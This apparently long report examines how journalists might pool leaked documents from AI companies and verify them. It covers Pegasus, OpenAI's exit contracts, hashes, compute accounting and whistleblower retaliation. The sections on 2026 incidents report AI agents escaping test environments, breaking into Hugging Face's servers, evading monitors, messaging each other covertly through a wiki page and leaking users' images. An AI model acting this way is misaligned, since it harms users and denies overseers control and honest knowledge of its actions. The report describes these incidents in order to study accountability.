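The Pegasus Project began with much less detailed evidence. Forbidden Stories, a non-profit newsroom in Paris, and the human rights group Amnesty International obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. They believed customers of the Israeli company NSO Group had picked these numbers as possible targets for its Pegasus spyware, which can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. The list had no names or heading, and Forbidden Stories won't say where it came from.

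More than 80 journalists from 17 news organisations identified the owners of over 1,000 numbers. At least 188 of the owners were journalists and at least 10 were heads of state, according to the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a partner in the project. That made the list look suspicious, but reporters could not have established much more without a laboratory. Amnesty International's *Case study* describes its Security Lab as another partner, and the main claim depended on the lab's work.

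The lab examined 67 phones whose numbers were on the list. It found infections on 23 and signs of an attempt on 14, while the other 30 tests were inconclusive. Fifteen of the phones were Androids, which don't keep the logs needed for this kind of work. Of the 52 iPhones, 34, or about 65%, had traces of an infection or an attempt.

That percentage is not a reliable estimate for the whole list. The lab tested about 0.1% of the numbers, and Zero Day's *The NSO "Surveillance List"* points out that the owners of those numbers may have been people already suspected of being targets. In that case, the tests would have found a lot of spyware even if the list had nothing to do with Pegasus.

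The timing is much harder to dismiss. The list recorded when someone added each number. On 27 phones, Amnesty found 84 traces of Pegasus that closely followed these times, 59 of them within 20 minutes and 15 within one minute. A year contains about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes, so matches this close would have been rare if the two sets of times were unrelated. Choosing phones that were likely to be infected could explain the high number of infections, but not why they came minutes after the number went on the list.

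NSO denied that the phone numbers were those of its customers' targets. It suggested that they came from a service for HLR lookups, which check with a phone network whether a phone is switched on and roughly where it is. OCCRP replied that this could be true without contradicting the reporting, because a spy might well check that a phone was on before attacking it. A source who knew NSO's systems said that Pegasus had such lookups built in.

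NSO's chief executive, Shalev Hulio, also thought that 50,000 was far too many. He said the company had 45 clients with about 100 targets each per year, or 4,500 a year in total. At that rate, reaching 50,000 would take about 11 years, but the Guardian dated the list from 2016, only five years earlier. If Hulio's figures were right, more than half of the numbers can't have been actual targets. This is a good argument against calling it a list of hacked phones, but a weak one against OCCRP's claim that customers had selected the numbers and might never have attacked many of them.

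The partners made this harder for themselves by describing the list in different ways. The Guardian wrote cautiously of "people of interest", while Amnesty said the data was "irrefutably linked" to potential targets. Zero Day attributes much of the confusion to these differences, although it accepts the central finding that some governments used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents. The partners could have agreed on one sentence before publication with very little effort.

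Before publication, Forbidden Stories and Amnesty asked Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, to review the forensic work. Citizen Lab received copies of data from several phones, with no other information about them, and confirmed infections on four. It judged the method sound in *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International's Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021). Citizen Lab had made its own list of the hidden programs that Pegasus runs, which included 28 of the 45 on Amnesty's list. The two labs had exchanged some data on Pegasus servers in 2020 but had developed their methods separately. Amnesty released its tools with the *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021), so anyone with a suspect phone could try them.

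OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds* (2021) records that NSO still dismissed the report as "speculative and baseless assumptions". But the US government put NSO on a trade blocklist that November, and Apple sued the company a few weeks later, praising the work of both labs.

Pegasus seems the best precedent of the three for an AI consortium, because reporters would again need technical partners from the start. Most couldn't interpret a training log any better than they could examine an infected phone. But the Pegasus evidence was on the victims' phones, where NSO couldn't stop anyone from looking. Reporters investigating AI would often lack such evidence, because an AI incident leaves records like that only if it reaches somebody outside the company.

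### What has leaked from AI companies

The clearest case so far involved a few contracts that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, revealed that the contracts included a promise never to criticise the company. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause.

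A few days later Vox published details from leaked company documents. They included April 2023 papers, signed by Altman, for the company that held employees' equity. The papers gave OpenAI broad power to cancel that equity. Altman's first statement could still be true, because OpenAI might never have used the power. His signature made the second statement hard to believe, although chief executives do sign things they haven't read. OpenAI apologised, took the promise out of its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

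The leak did not require a consortium because one reporter could read the contracts, the signatures were easy to recognise, and many former employees presumably had copies of the same forms. The leak worked because Altman had made a specific public statement that a document could contradict. OpenAI's statements about how it trains and tests models are often vaguer, and the documents behind them are harder to read.

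A related dispute followed in July, when insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop staff from contacting them. It published its whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raises the question of how much of the policy was public relations.

The OpenAI Files, from June 2025, consisted mostly of public material rather than leaked documents. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, collected court filings, news reports, open letters, statements by former employees and OpenAI's announcements, and arranged them by subjects such as the company's restructuring and its leaders' conflicts of interest. The files showed, for instance, that OpenAI had once promised to cap its early investors' returns at 100 times their money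 and later planned to remove the limit.

This was a kind of pooling, and its great advantage was that almost anyone could check it. Companies contradict themselves in public fairly often, and people can point this out without risking their jobs. But this method can't uncover test results that a company never published.

In September 2026 the news was mostly about incidents. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and used it to message each other. OpenAI confirmed that it had known about this and had not reported it (Forlini, 2026, *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*). Later that month OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed other episodes, including one in which agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models.

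Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating a huge number of cases in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. For example, models had escaped from test environments or tried to get around the systems monitoring them. Unnamed sources said that many of the cases were not yet public.

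This was important news because the public had heard of only a handful of incidents, but the number is very hard to interpret. It covers two companies and some outside researchers, with no separate figure for each. It also mixes successful attempts with failures, and real-world events with tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the cases had caused no known harm.

A count of incidents also depends on how much a company tests. Suppose one developer runs a million tests and its model misbehaves in 1% of them, while another runs 100,000 tests and its model misbehaves in 5%. The first developer would have 10,000 incidents and the second 5,000, even though the second one's model misbehaves five times as often. A headline based on the totals would make the first developer look worse because it ran more tests. Anthropic does publish some rates. Its model Opus 5.5 tried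 to escape in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, but it couldn't complete those tasks without escaping, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

If reporters had both companies' incident logs, they could separate the tests from the real events and compare rates. They would still have to account for differing definitions, as with Uber's city counts.

### Has anyone pooled documents from several AI companies?

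None of these AI stories drew on confidential documents from more than one company. Mills came closest, since her sources described work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but she doesn't mention having documents from either. The exit agreements came from OpenAI, and the OpenAI Files were also about that company.

The technology consortia didn't compare confidential documents from rival companies either. Haugen and MacGann each leaked from a single employer. The Pegasus reporters combined a list from an unknown source with evidence from dozens of phones and from court records, but all of it was about one company's product. So there is no good example of journalists making such a comparison, in AI or elsewhere in technology. The proposal's first claim, that pooling reveals things single sources cannot, is therefore mostly untested for AI.

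The lack of a known case doesn't show that pooling can't work. To protect a source, reporters sometimes hide that they have documents, so some may have pooled leaks without disclosing it. Opportunities would also be rare, because even willing journalists would need useful leaks from two companies on the same subject at about the same time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five frontier developers and that each independently has a 10% chance per year of a substantial leak about its incidents. The chance that at least two of them have such a leak in any given year is only about 8%, and the chance that this doesn't happen in any of three years is about 77%. The absence of such a story since 2024 is about what we should expect, even on fairly generous assumptions about leaks.

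The chances improve if one leak encourages another, or if somebody can keep the first leak until a second arrives. With the same numbers, the chance that at least two of the five developers have a leak within three years is about 41%. But by then the older documents might describe models the developer had already replaced.

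## How could outsiders check a leaked claim about AI training or deployment?

Reporters who receive a document from inside an AI company have to check whether it really came from the company, whether its contents are true, and whether it represents what the company usually does.

A leak about Meta's chatbots shows that the answers can differ. In 2025 Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of internal rules, some of which allowed the bots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. But according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, its spokesman called those passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta had removed them. This is hard to accept, because the document also recorded that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules,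 including its chief ethicist. The passages probably were the policy. How often the bots actually talked to children in this way is another matter, and Reuters would have needed chat logs to find out. (The Wall Street Journal had already reported that the bots flirted with teenagers, so it did happen.)

### Which checks carry over from financial leaks?

The Panama Papers reporters could compare the leak with many outside records, including public registers and court rulings, according to Inquirer News' *News group claims huge trove of data on offshore accounts* (2016). Most of these records came from sources other than Mossack Fonseca, and a forger could not have changed them.

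Reporters investigating AI have few records to check a leaked claim against, and no public register lists training runs or safety tests. Norway, by contrast, publishes the vessel, species, weight, time and area for every registered fishing trip, according to GIJN's *Tips for Using AI as a Reporting Tool to Uncover Wrongdoing*. A reporter with a trawler's leaked logbook could therefore look up the trip. A register doesn't guarantee a story, though. A team at Oslo Metropolitan University spent more than two years comparing catches with quotas and found no clear discrepancies.

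Without outside records, reporters have to rely more on the document itself, and doing so has become riskier. In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user claimed to be an engineer at a food delivery company and said it gave its drivers a "desperation score" and offered the most desperate ones worse pay. Casey Newton, who runs the newsletter Platformer, asked for proof. The user sent him a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page technical paper full of charts and formulas.

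Both were fakes made with AI. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Newton admits that the paper fooled him at first because he couldn't tell that the technical parts were nonsense. He then did several things that any investigative reporter might do:

- He asked the source for current or former colleagues who could explain the paper, and the source had none to offer.
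- He uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which found a hidden watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI.
- He showed the paper to a former engineer at a ridesharing company, who found various mistakes. Such companies run experiments and write them up in narrowly focused documents, the engineer said, and they don't put sinister plans in writing.

The paper also supported every accusation in the original post, including some unrelated to the score. That should make a reporter suspicious, although a more careful forger would have avoided it. A DoorDash executive said in Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) that the accusations were "antithetical to how DoorDash operates", but this denial was less useful because a guilty company would probably have said much the same.

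Reporters therefore need experts to read leaked AI documents, even more than they do with financial leaks. Asking the company for a response is useful with both kinds of leak, since a company may confirm that a document is authentic in order to dispute its meaning, as Meta did. Reporters should be careful about accepting a whole collection because part of it is authentic. When Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign in 2017, it mixed real ones with fakes.

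Outsiders can also check claims about AI in a new way, by questioning the model. In late 2025 Richard Weiss, a user of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, got it to produce a long document about its own character and values. Models often make such things up, so he regenerated the answer 10 times. The text stayed the same except for one missing parenthesis. Willison (2025) held off reporting this in *Claude 4.5 Opus’ Soul Document* until Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained Claude on a real document. She added that the extracted versions weren't always completely accurate.

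Ten identical answers from one model showed that it had probably memorised something, but they were not ten independent sources. The check wouldn't work for an electricity bill or an incident log that the model never saw in training. The leaked text was authentic, but it soon stopped being a reliable guide to Anthropic's current policy. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) notes that about seven weeks later Anthropic published an official version of over 35,000 tokens (pieces of words). The extracted version had about 14,000.

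### What evidence would settle each kind of claim?

The table lists what reporters would want for five types of claim. "Select" means choosing authentic evidence that gives a misleading impression, which a company or a source might do.

| Claim about | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | How easy to forge or select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Logs of chip-hours that match a cloud provider's bills | Bills or power records that don't fit the stated figure | A single number is easy to forge. Logs that match another company's bills are hard. It is easy to leave out failed runs. |
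| Tests before deployment | Dated results for the exact version of the model that the company deployed | Access logs showing that staff used the model before the test | Reports are easy to backdate. It is easy to show only the best or worst of several runs. |
| Internal use | Usage logs and records of human review from many teams | Long unsupervised sessions that break the stated rules | A screenshot takes seconds to fake, while months of logs are much harder. One careless team can pass for the whole company. |
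| Incidents | Incident reports, system logs and the records of anyone affected outside | An outsider's record of an incident missing from the company's count | Transcripts are plain text and very easy to forge. A source can pick the most alarming one from thousands. |
| Pace of research | Timed comparisons of the same work with and without AI | The same comparison on other tasks, with a different result | Few people would need to forge anything, because there are so many measures to choose from. |

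A recent example shows how little outsiders can do to check claims about training compute, even though these look like the easiest to check because compute is a number. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing the company uses for training. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

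If a leaked document gave a much higher figure for the computation used in a training run, a reporter couldn't check it against outside records of Anthropic's total spending, because a single run costs too little by comparison. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, a common AI chip. At half its peak speed, the chip does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost around $56 million. That is less than 1% of the quarter's spending, and a run three times as large would still be less than 2%.

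Counting chips doesn't help much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. That range is useful for comparing companies but much too wide for checking a claim about one training run.

A leaked log showing 3 × 10²⁶ operations could be authentic and accurate without contradicting Anthropic's statement. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that the statement covers "most" of the models released that year. A few large ones could have used far more compute. Before publishing, a reporter would have to find out which model the log was about and whether the company had released it.

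Differing definitions also make leaked claims hard to check. Cloud companies like Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Anthropic pays for the computing this uses, while OpenAI did not before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Two leaked budgets could therefore differ because of contract terms. Companies may also have reasons to relabel their spending. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the computing that companies use to make models more capable. They look for a definition that would still work if a company tried to describe its work as something else, and they would rather count too much than too little. A consortium would need to take the same approach to a large "safety research" line in a leaked budget.

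Companies have made few precise statements about their internal use of AI that outsiders could check. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest asking developers how long models usually work without a human steering them, and what share of the changes to the software that trains new models a human expert reviews. They think developers may hesitate to answer because competitors could learn how they work and regulators might take an interest. But if a company stated publicly that experts review 90% of changes, for example, an insider with the review records could show that the real figure was 40%.

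Claims about the pace of research are the hardest to check. Outsiders can look at the code counts that companies publish and test the public models, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR concluded in November 2026 that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A leaked staff survey in which engineers said they worked four times as fast would be evidence of what they believe rather than a measurement of their speed.

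### How much does a second source add?

Suppose, for illustration, that a reporter hears a developer skipped a safety test before its staff began using a model, and that 10% of such claims are true. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true and 900 false.

The reporter then receives a document that supports the claim. Documents like this turn up for 50% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, so the document is five times as likely if the claim is true. That leaves 50 true claims with a document and 90 false ones. The probability that this claim is true rises from 10% to 36% (50 out of 140).

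Next, an employee who hasn't seen the document describes the same events from memory. Suppose this happens for 40% of the remaining true claims and 10% of the remaining false ones. That leaves 20 true claims and 9 false ones, so the probability that a remaining claim is true is 20 out of 29, or 69%.

It is quicker to do this with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

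The odds start at 1 to 9. The document multiplies them by five and the employee by four, which gives 20 to 9. This shortcut only works if the two sources are independent. If the employee had merely read the reporter's copy of the document, they would repeat its contents whether these were right or wrong. The multiplier would be one and the probability would stay at 36%. (An employee who had seen the document on the company's own system would at least help to rule out forgery.)

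A hundred newsrooms reading the same leaked file still have only one source. They may notice things that a single newsroom would miss, and a laboratory with its own methods can catch errors in the analysis, as Citizen Lab could in the Pegasus case. But none of them can tell whether the person who wrote the document was mistaken.

The example also shows that leaked documents are weaker evidence when they are easy to forge. Newton writes that for most of his career, an 18-page technical paper would have seemed credible largely because it would have taken so long to make. If supporting documents now turned up for 40% of false claims instead of 10%, the same document would raise the probability that a claim is true from 10% to only about 12%. Reporters would have to rely almost entirely on witnesses and outside records.

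Evidence from a second company is valuable when both companies have dealt with the same event or supplier. If one company's AI agent broke into another's systems, for instance, the victim's logs would be an independent source that the first company had no chance to edit. A rival's files will usually be irrelevant to a claim that a developer skipped a test.

A rival's files can also change the starting probability. Suppose leaks from several other developers showed that skipping this test was common, so that 30% seemed a better starting point than 10%. The first document would then raise the probability to 68%, almost as high as the document and the employee together raised it before. This is a benefit of pooling, but it could be unfair to a developer that was more careful than its rivals. I would be uncomfortable if a newspaper accused a company mainly because of what its competitors do.

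Pooling probably helps most in judging whether a document is typical, for instance whether one developer's log contains an unusual number of incidents. That comparison works only if the companies measure the same thing. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve of their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that "Labs rarely share this kind of data". But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Leaked figures would have the same problem.

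### Hashes, compute accounting and confidential computing

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string. If a company publishes the hash of a test report in March and the report itself in June, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the report hasn't changed since March.

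A source or a consortium can prove when it had a document by publishing the document's hash, without the company's help. Suppose a consortium receives a document in March and publishes its hash. In June the company announces an incident that the document describes. The consortium can prove that it had the document before the announcement, so nobody could have forged it by copying the announcement.

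A company can give each employee a slightly different copy of a document. It could then identify a leaker by hashing every copy and seeing whose matched the consortium's hash. The consortium can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, as long as only a trusted checker ever sees the string.

A published hash shows that a record existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but the record may still be false. A company could also write a favourable report and an unfavourable one, publish hashes of both and later release whichever it preferred. Numbering every report in advance would make the missing one obvious.

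Compute accounting is a way of checking that a company has declared all its large uses of computing. It has three steps:

1. The checker estimates how much computing the company's chips did in total, for example from chip-hours or power use.
2. The company declares what it used the chips for, and the checker tests these declarations, perhaps by rerunning small parts of the work.
3. The checker adds up the verified uses and compares them with the total.

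If very little compute is left over, the company can't have hidden a large training run. This check can prove that a developer has trained no model above a certain size, a use suggested in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A leaked document could hardly ever prove that something didn't happen, since it can only show what somebody wrote down.

The sums are difficult in practice. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so the declared and actual totals can differ even if nobody has cheated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ operations that might really have involved 1.5 × 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues add that a chip may do from under 1% to around 90% of its theoretical maximum work, depending on the task and the software.

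If a powerful model needs only a small share of a company's computing, a small audit error could hide its training. On the rough figures above, an audit that was wrong by 2% could miss an entire run of 10²⁶ operations. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, and this seems right for agreements meant to catch every capable model. Compute accounting could still reveal a much larger hidden run.

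Confirming how much computing a developer used requires the cooperation of whoever runs the data centre. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a cloud provider might confirm a customer's usage without revealing how the customer's model works. The provider would presumably want the customer's permission. A leaked cloud bill would be a cruder substitute, but it wouldn't require anyone's permission.

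Confidential computing is a way to test a model without seeing it. The company loads its encrypted model into a chip with special security features, and the checker loads encrypted test questions. Both sides can inspect the program that will run the test, and the chip is designed to let only that program use the model and the questions. The chip then signs the result to show that it came from the agreed program. The checker learns whether the model passed, and the company never sees the questions.

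The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. A company that disputed a leaked test result could let a consortium repeat the test this way, which would be far more convincing than a denial. But the consortium couldn't do it alone, and the chips may not be secure enough. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and a competitor's versions of this and related technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold.

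### Six layers, including protected interviews

Baker and colleagues combine these ideas in a proposal for checking whether countries and companies follow rules on large-scale AI. They have in mind projects that use thousands of chips for months. Their six layers are:

1. security features inside AI chips, which would keep a record of what the chips did
2. network taps, which would record some of the data passing between chips
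3. sensors for things like power use, combined with compute accounting
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. spying by national intelligence agencies.

The first three layers need equipment in the data centre, so a company would have to agree to it or a government would have to order it. Baker and colleagues expect that companies could get around them until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. Intelligence agencies don't need cooperation, but a group of journalists can't use them and would lose its independence if it tried.

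The most interesting part for a consortium is the whistleblower programme, in which the company would regularly send employees to a nearby building that the checker controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. Inside, an employee would read the company's confidential statements about their own work on a supervised computer. Representatives of the company and the checker would both be in the room, but neither could see the screen. The checker would take only a hash from the computer, to confirm that the employee had read the same statements the company had submitted elsewhere.

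The employee could then tell the checker privately that a statement was false, without handing over any code or documents. Forgery would be much less of a problem, because the company itself would have supplied the statements. This would also protect trade secrets better than an ordinary leak.

In interviews, the checker would question staff who may not want to report anything and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Interviews and voluntary reporting both depend on how many people know the truth. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its 2023 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose each person who knew about a false statement had an independent 1% chance of reporting it (another invented number). The chance of at least one report would be about 94% if all 287 GPT-4 contributors knew, but about 18% if the company had told only 20 people.

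A company with something to hide would therefore tell as few people as possible and choose loyal ones. Baker and colleagues also warn that fewer people will need to know as AI takes over more of the work.

A consortium could run a whistleblower programme without the company's cooperation, but it would lose the regular visits that hide who has spoken. It could still limit what it asks of employees. For example, a reporter could show an employee one of the company's public statements and ask only whether it matched what they had seen at work. The answer would be weaker evidence than a document, but the employee wouldn't have to copy or remove anything.

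## How are insiders identified and punished, and what protects them?

An employee who opens, prints or copies a confidential document usually leaves a trace in the employer's records, but one who answers a reporter's question from memory may leave no trace at work.

### How a company looks for a source

Most large companies keep documents on systems that log who opened each file and when. After a leak, the security team can list everyone who opened the document and look for anything unusual about them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, says that OpenAI built its own tool that uses internal Slack messages and email to work out which employees had access to leaked information. AIWI relies on public reports for this claim and did not ask OpenAI about it.

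Logs can quickly narrow the search for a source, as the case of Reality Winner shows. In 2017 Winner, who worked for an American intelligence contractor, sent a secret report to The Intercept, a news site. The Intercept gave the government a copy while checking that the report was authentic. Investigators found that six people had printed it. Of the six, only Winner had exchanged emails with The Intercept from her work computer, and those emails were about a podcast.

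The right of reply creates a serious risk for insiders. When a consortium shows a company its evidence, the company learns which logs to search, and even a detailed question can reveal which document a reporter has.

Marked copies, described in the previous section, are another risk. If each employee has a slightly different version of a document, one quoted sentence may be enough to identify the leaker. Reporters can paraphrase the text, but a company can just as easily vary the figures, and publishing one of those could also identify the leaker.

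Some sources are easy to find without any technology. If eight people worked on a safety test and a story describes an argument at one of their meetings, their manager can probably guess who talked. A manager might also recognise someone's writing style, or compare an anonymous message with years of office chat. A short tip gives them little to compare, and a source can ask a reporter or a language model to rewrite a longer one. (An employee of an AI company should probably not use their employer's chatbot for this.)

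### Sixty suspects, then five

Suppose an insider gives a consortium a test report that 60 people at the company have opened. If the consortium publishes the report, the company has 60 suspects.

The insider then adds a planning memo that 45 people have opened, but only 5 people have opened both documents. If the company assumes that one person leaked both, it now has 5 suspects instead of 60. A third document that only 2 of those 5 had opened would leave 2 suspects.

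Unfortunately, the second document also makes the story convincing. In the previous section's example, an independent second source raised the probability that a claim was true from 36% to 69%. If the memo were as useful as that source, it would nearly double the probability while cutting the number of suspects by more than 90%. It would probably be less useful, because both documents came from the same person, who could have forged them.

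It is much better to get the second document from a different insider. Forgery becomes less likely, and neither source needs to be among the 5 people who opened both documents, since 60 + 45 − 5 = 100 people opened at least one. But the company may not realise that it has two leakers and may start by questioning the 5, who could all be innocent. A consortium ought to worry about them as well as its sources.

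The size of the overlap matters more than the number of people who opened the second document. If 54 of the original 60 had also opened an all-staff memo, adding that memo would leave 54 suspects. But such memos rarely contain much that a company wants to hide.

Reporters can't see the access logs, so they would have to ask the source roughly who else could open each file. They could also use the second document only to check the first, without quoting it or asking the company about it. This would protect the source better, but readers would have to trust that the reporters had done the check.

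### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company.

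OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The researchers published a letter a week later, and OpenAI replied that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

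OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not give the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers dispute this. Their letter, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and their posts on X give a separate account for each of them:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood.
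- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow what the models are doing and why. He shared materials outside OpenAI after removing sensitive details. The letter says that he consulted his managers throughout and discussed the work with board members and top executives.
- Wang says that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove it and that the department failed to do so. She later clicked on a sensitive email by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.

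All three deny leaking information for a September article in The Information about a supposed change to OpenAI's models that would make them harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own work on the subject. They also mention rumours about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

Neither side disputes that Korbak talked to METR or that Balesni shared edited materials. They disagree about whether the rules allowed this. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say OpenAI was still writing them during the investigation. Both could be right if the general rules on confidential information were clear and the rules for working with METR were not. An outsider would need to read the policies and the messages to settle this. Wang's case is different because the reason she says OpenAI gave her had nothing to do with outside groups. She still sees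 the dismissals as a warning to anyone who raises concerns or works closely with such groups.

The contact with METR was politically sensitive by then. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI why it had given METR and another outside group, Redwood, data from only a limited period, and whether it had refused them anything. The letter shows why both sides would care about exactly what Korbak had told METR, though not why OpenAI dismissed him.

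An access channel is supposed to spare employees this sort of risk, because the company has agreed to the contact. If Korbak is right, that agreement did not protect the person who talked. Even if OpenAI is right, its silence about the details leaves other employees unsure which conversations are safe. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss individual staff in public, but with little effort it could still set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as Korbak and colleagues ask.

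### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's similar announcement of his resignation from OpenAI in 2024, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) by the technology blogger paddo.

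Coxon does not appear to have disclosed any documents, and the news reports don't mention any. He gave his opinion of the two companies and described what people there believed. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was worried that it would do so under pressure.

Coxon's account still had some value as evidence. His former colleagues could immediately confirm one of his claims, that people building AI really believe it could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. A second serving employee, Samuel Marks, also publicly backed Coxon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. These statements are good evidence of what people at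 Anthropic think, but almost no evidence of whether the company ran a particular test, which is the sort of question a consortium would want to answer.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to speak openly, because he had been at the company for four months and employees have to stay for six before they receive any. He kept his equity in OpenAI. In 2024, people who wouldn't promise silence had risked losing their vested equity under OpenAI's exit agreements. Coxon has become a prominent campaigner for regulation, and on 5 October he testified to the New York City Council with former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited other insiders to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

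Coxon could speak openly partly because he was describing opinions. An insider who gave a reporter a training log would be in a much weaker position, because doing so could break a contract and possibly the law.

Top researchers have some protection that most whistleblowers lack, because their employers badly need them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, who often criticise company strategy in public. The OpenAI dismissals suggest that this protection has limits. Contractors and junior engineers probably have even less protection, though they may be just as likely to see a problem.

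### What happened to 30 earlier whistleblowers

The best recent data on retaliation comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). (Mauricio Baker also worked on the six-layer verification proposal in the previous section.) Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each one, they spent about 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields, such as the person's job, their motives and what happened to them.

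Many of the findings are ranges because some cases were unclear from the sources. Employers or others retaliated against at least 17 of the 30 people (57%), or 20 (67%) if the unclear cases also involved retaliation.

| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of some kind | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to the person's career | 43–57% |
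| Benefit to the person's career | 17–30% |
| The person sought anonymity | 13% |

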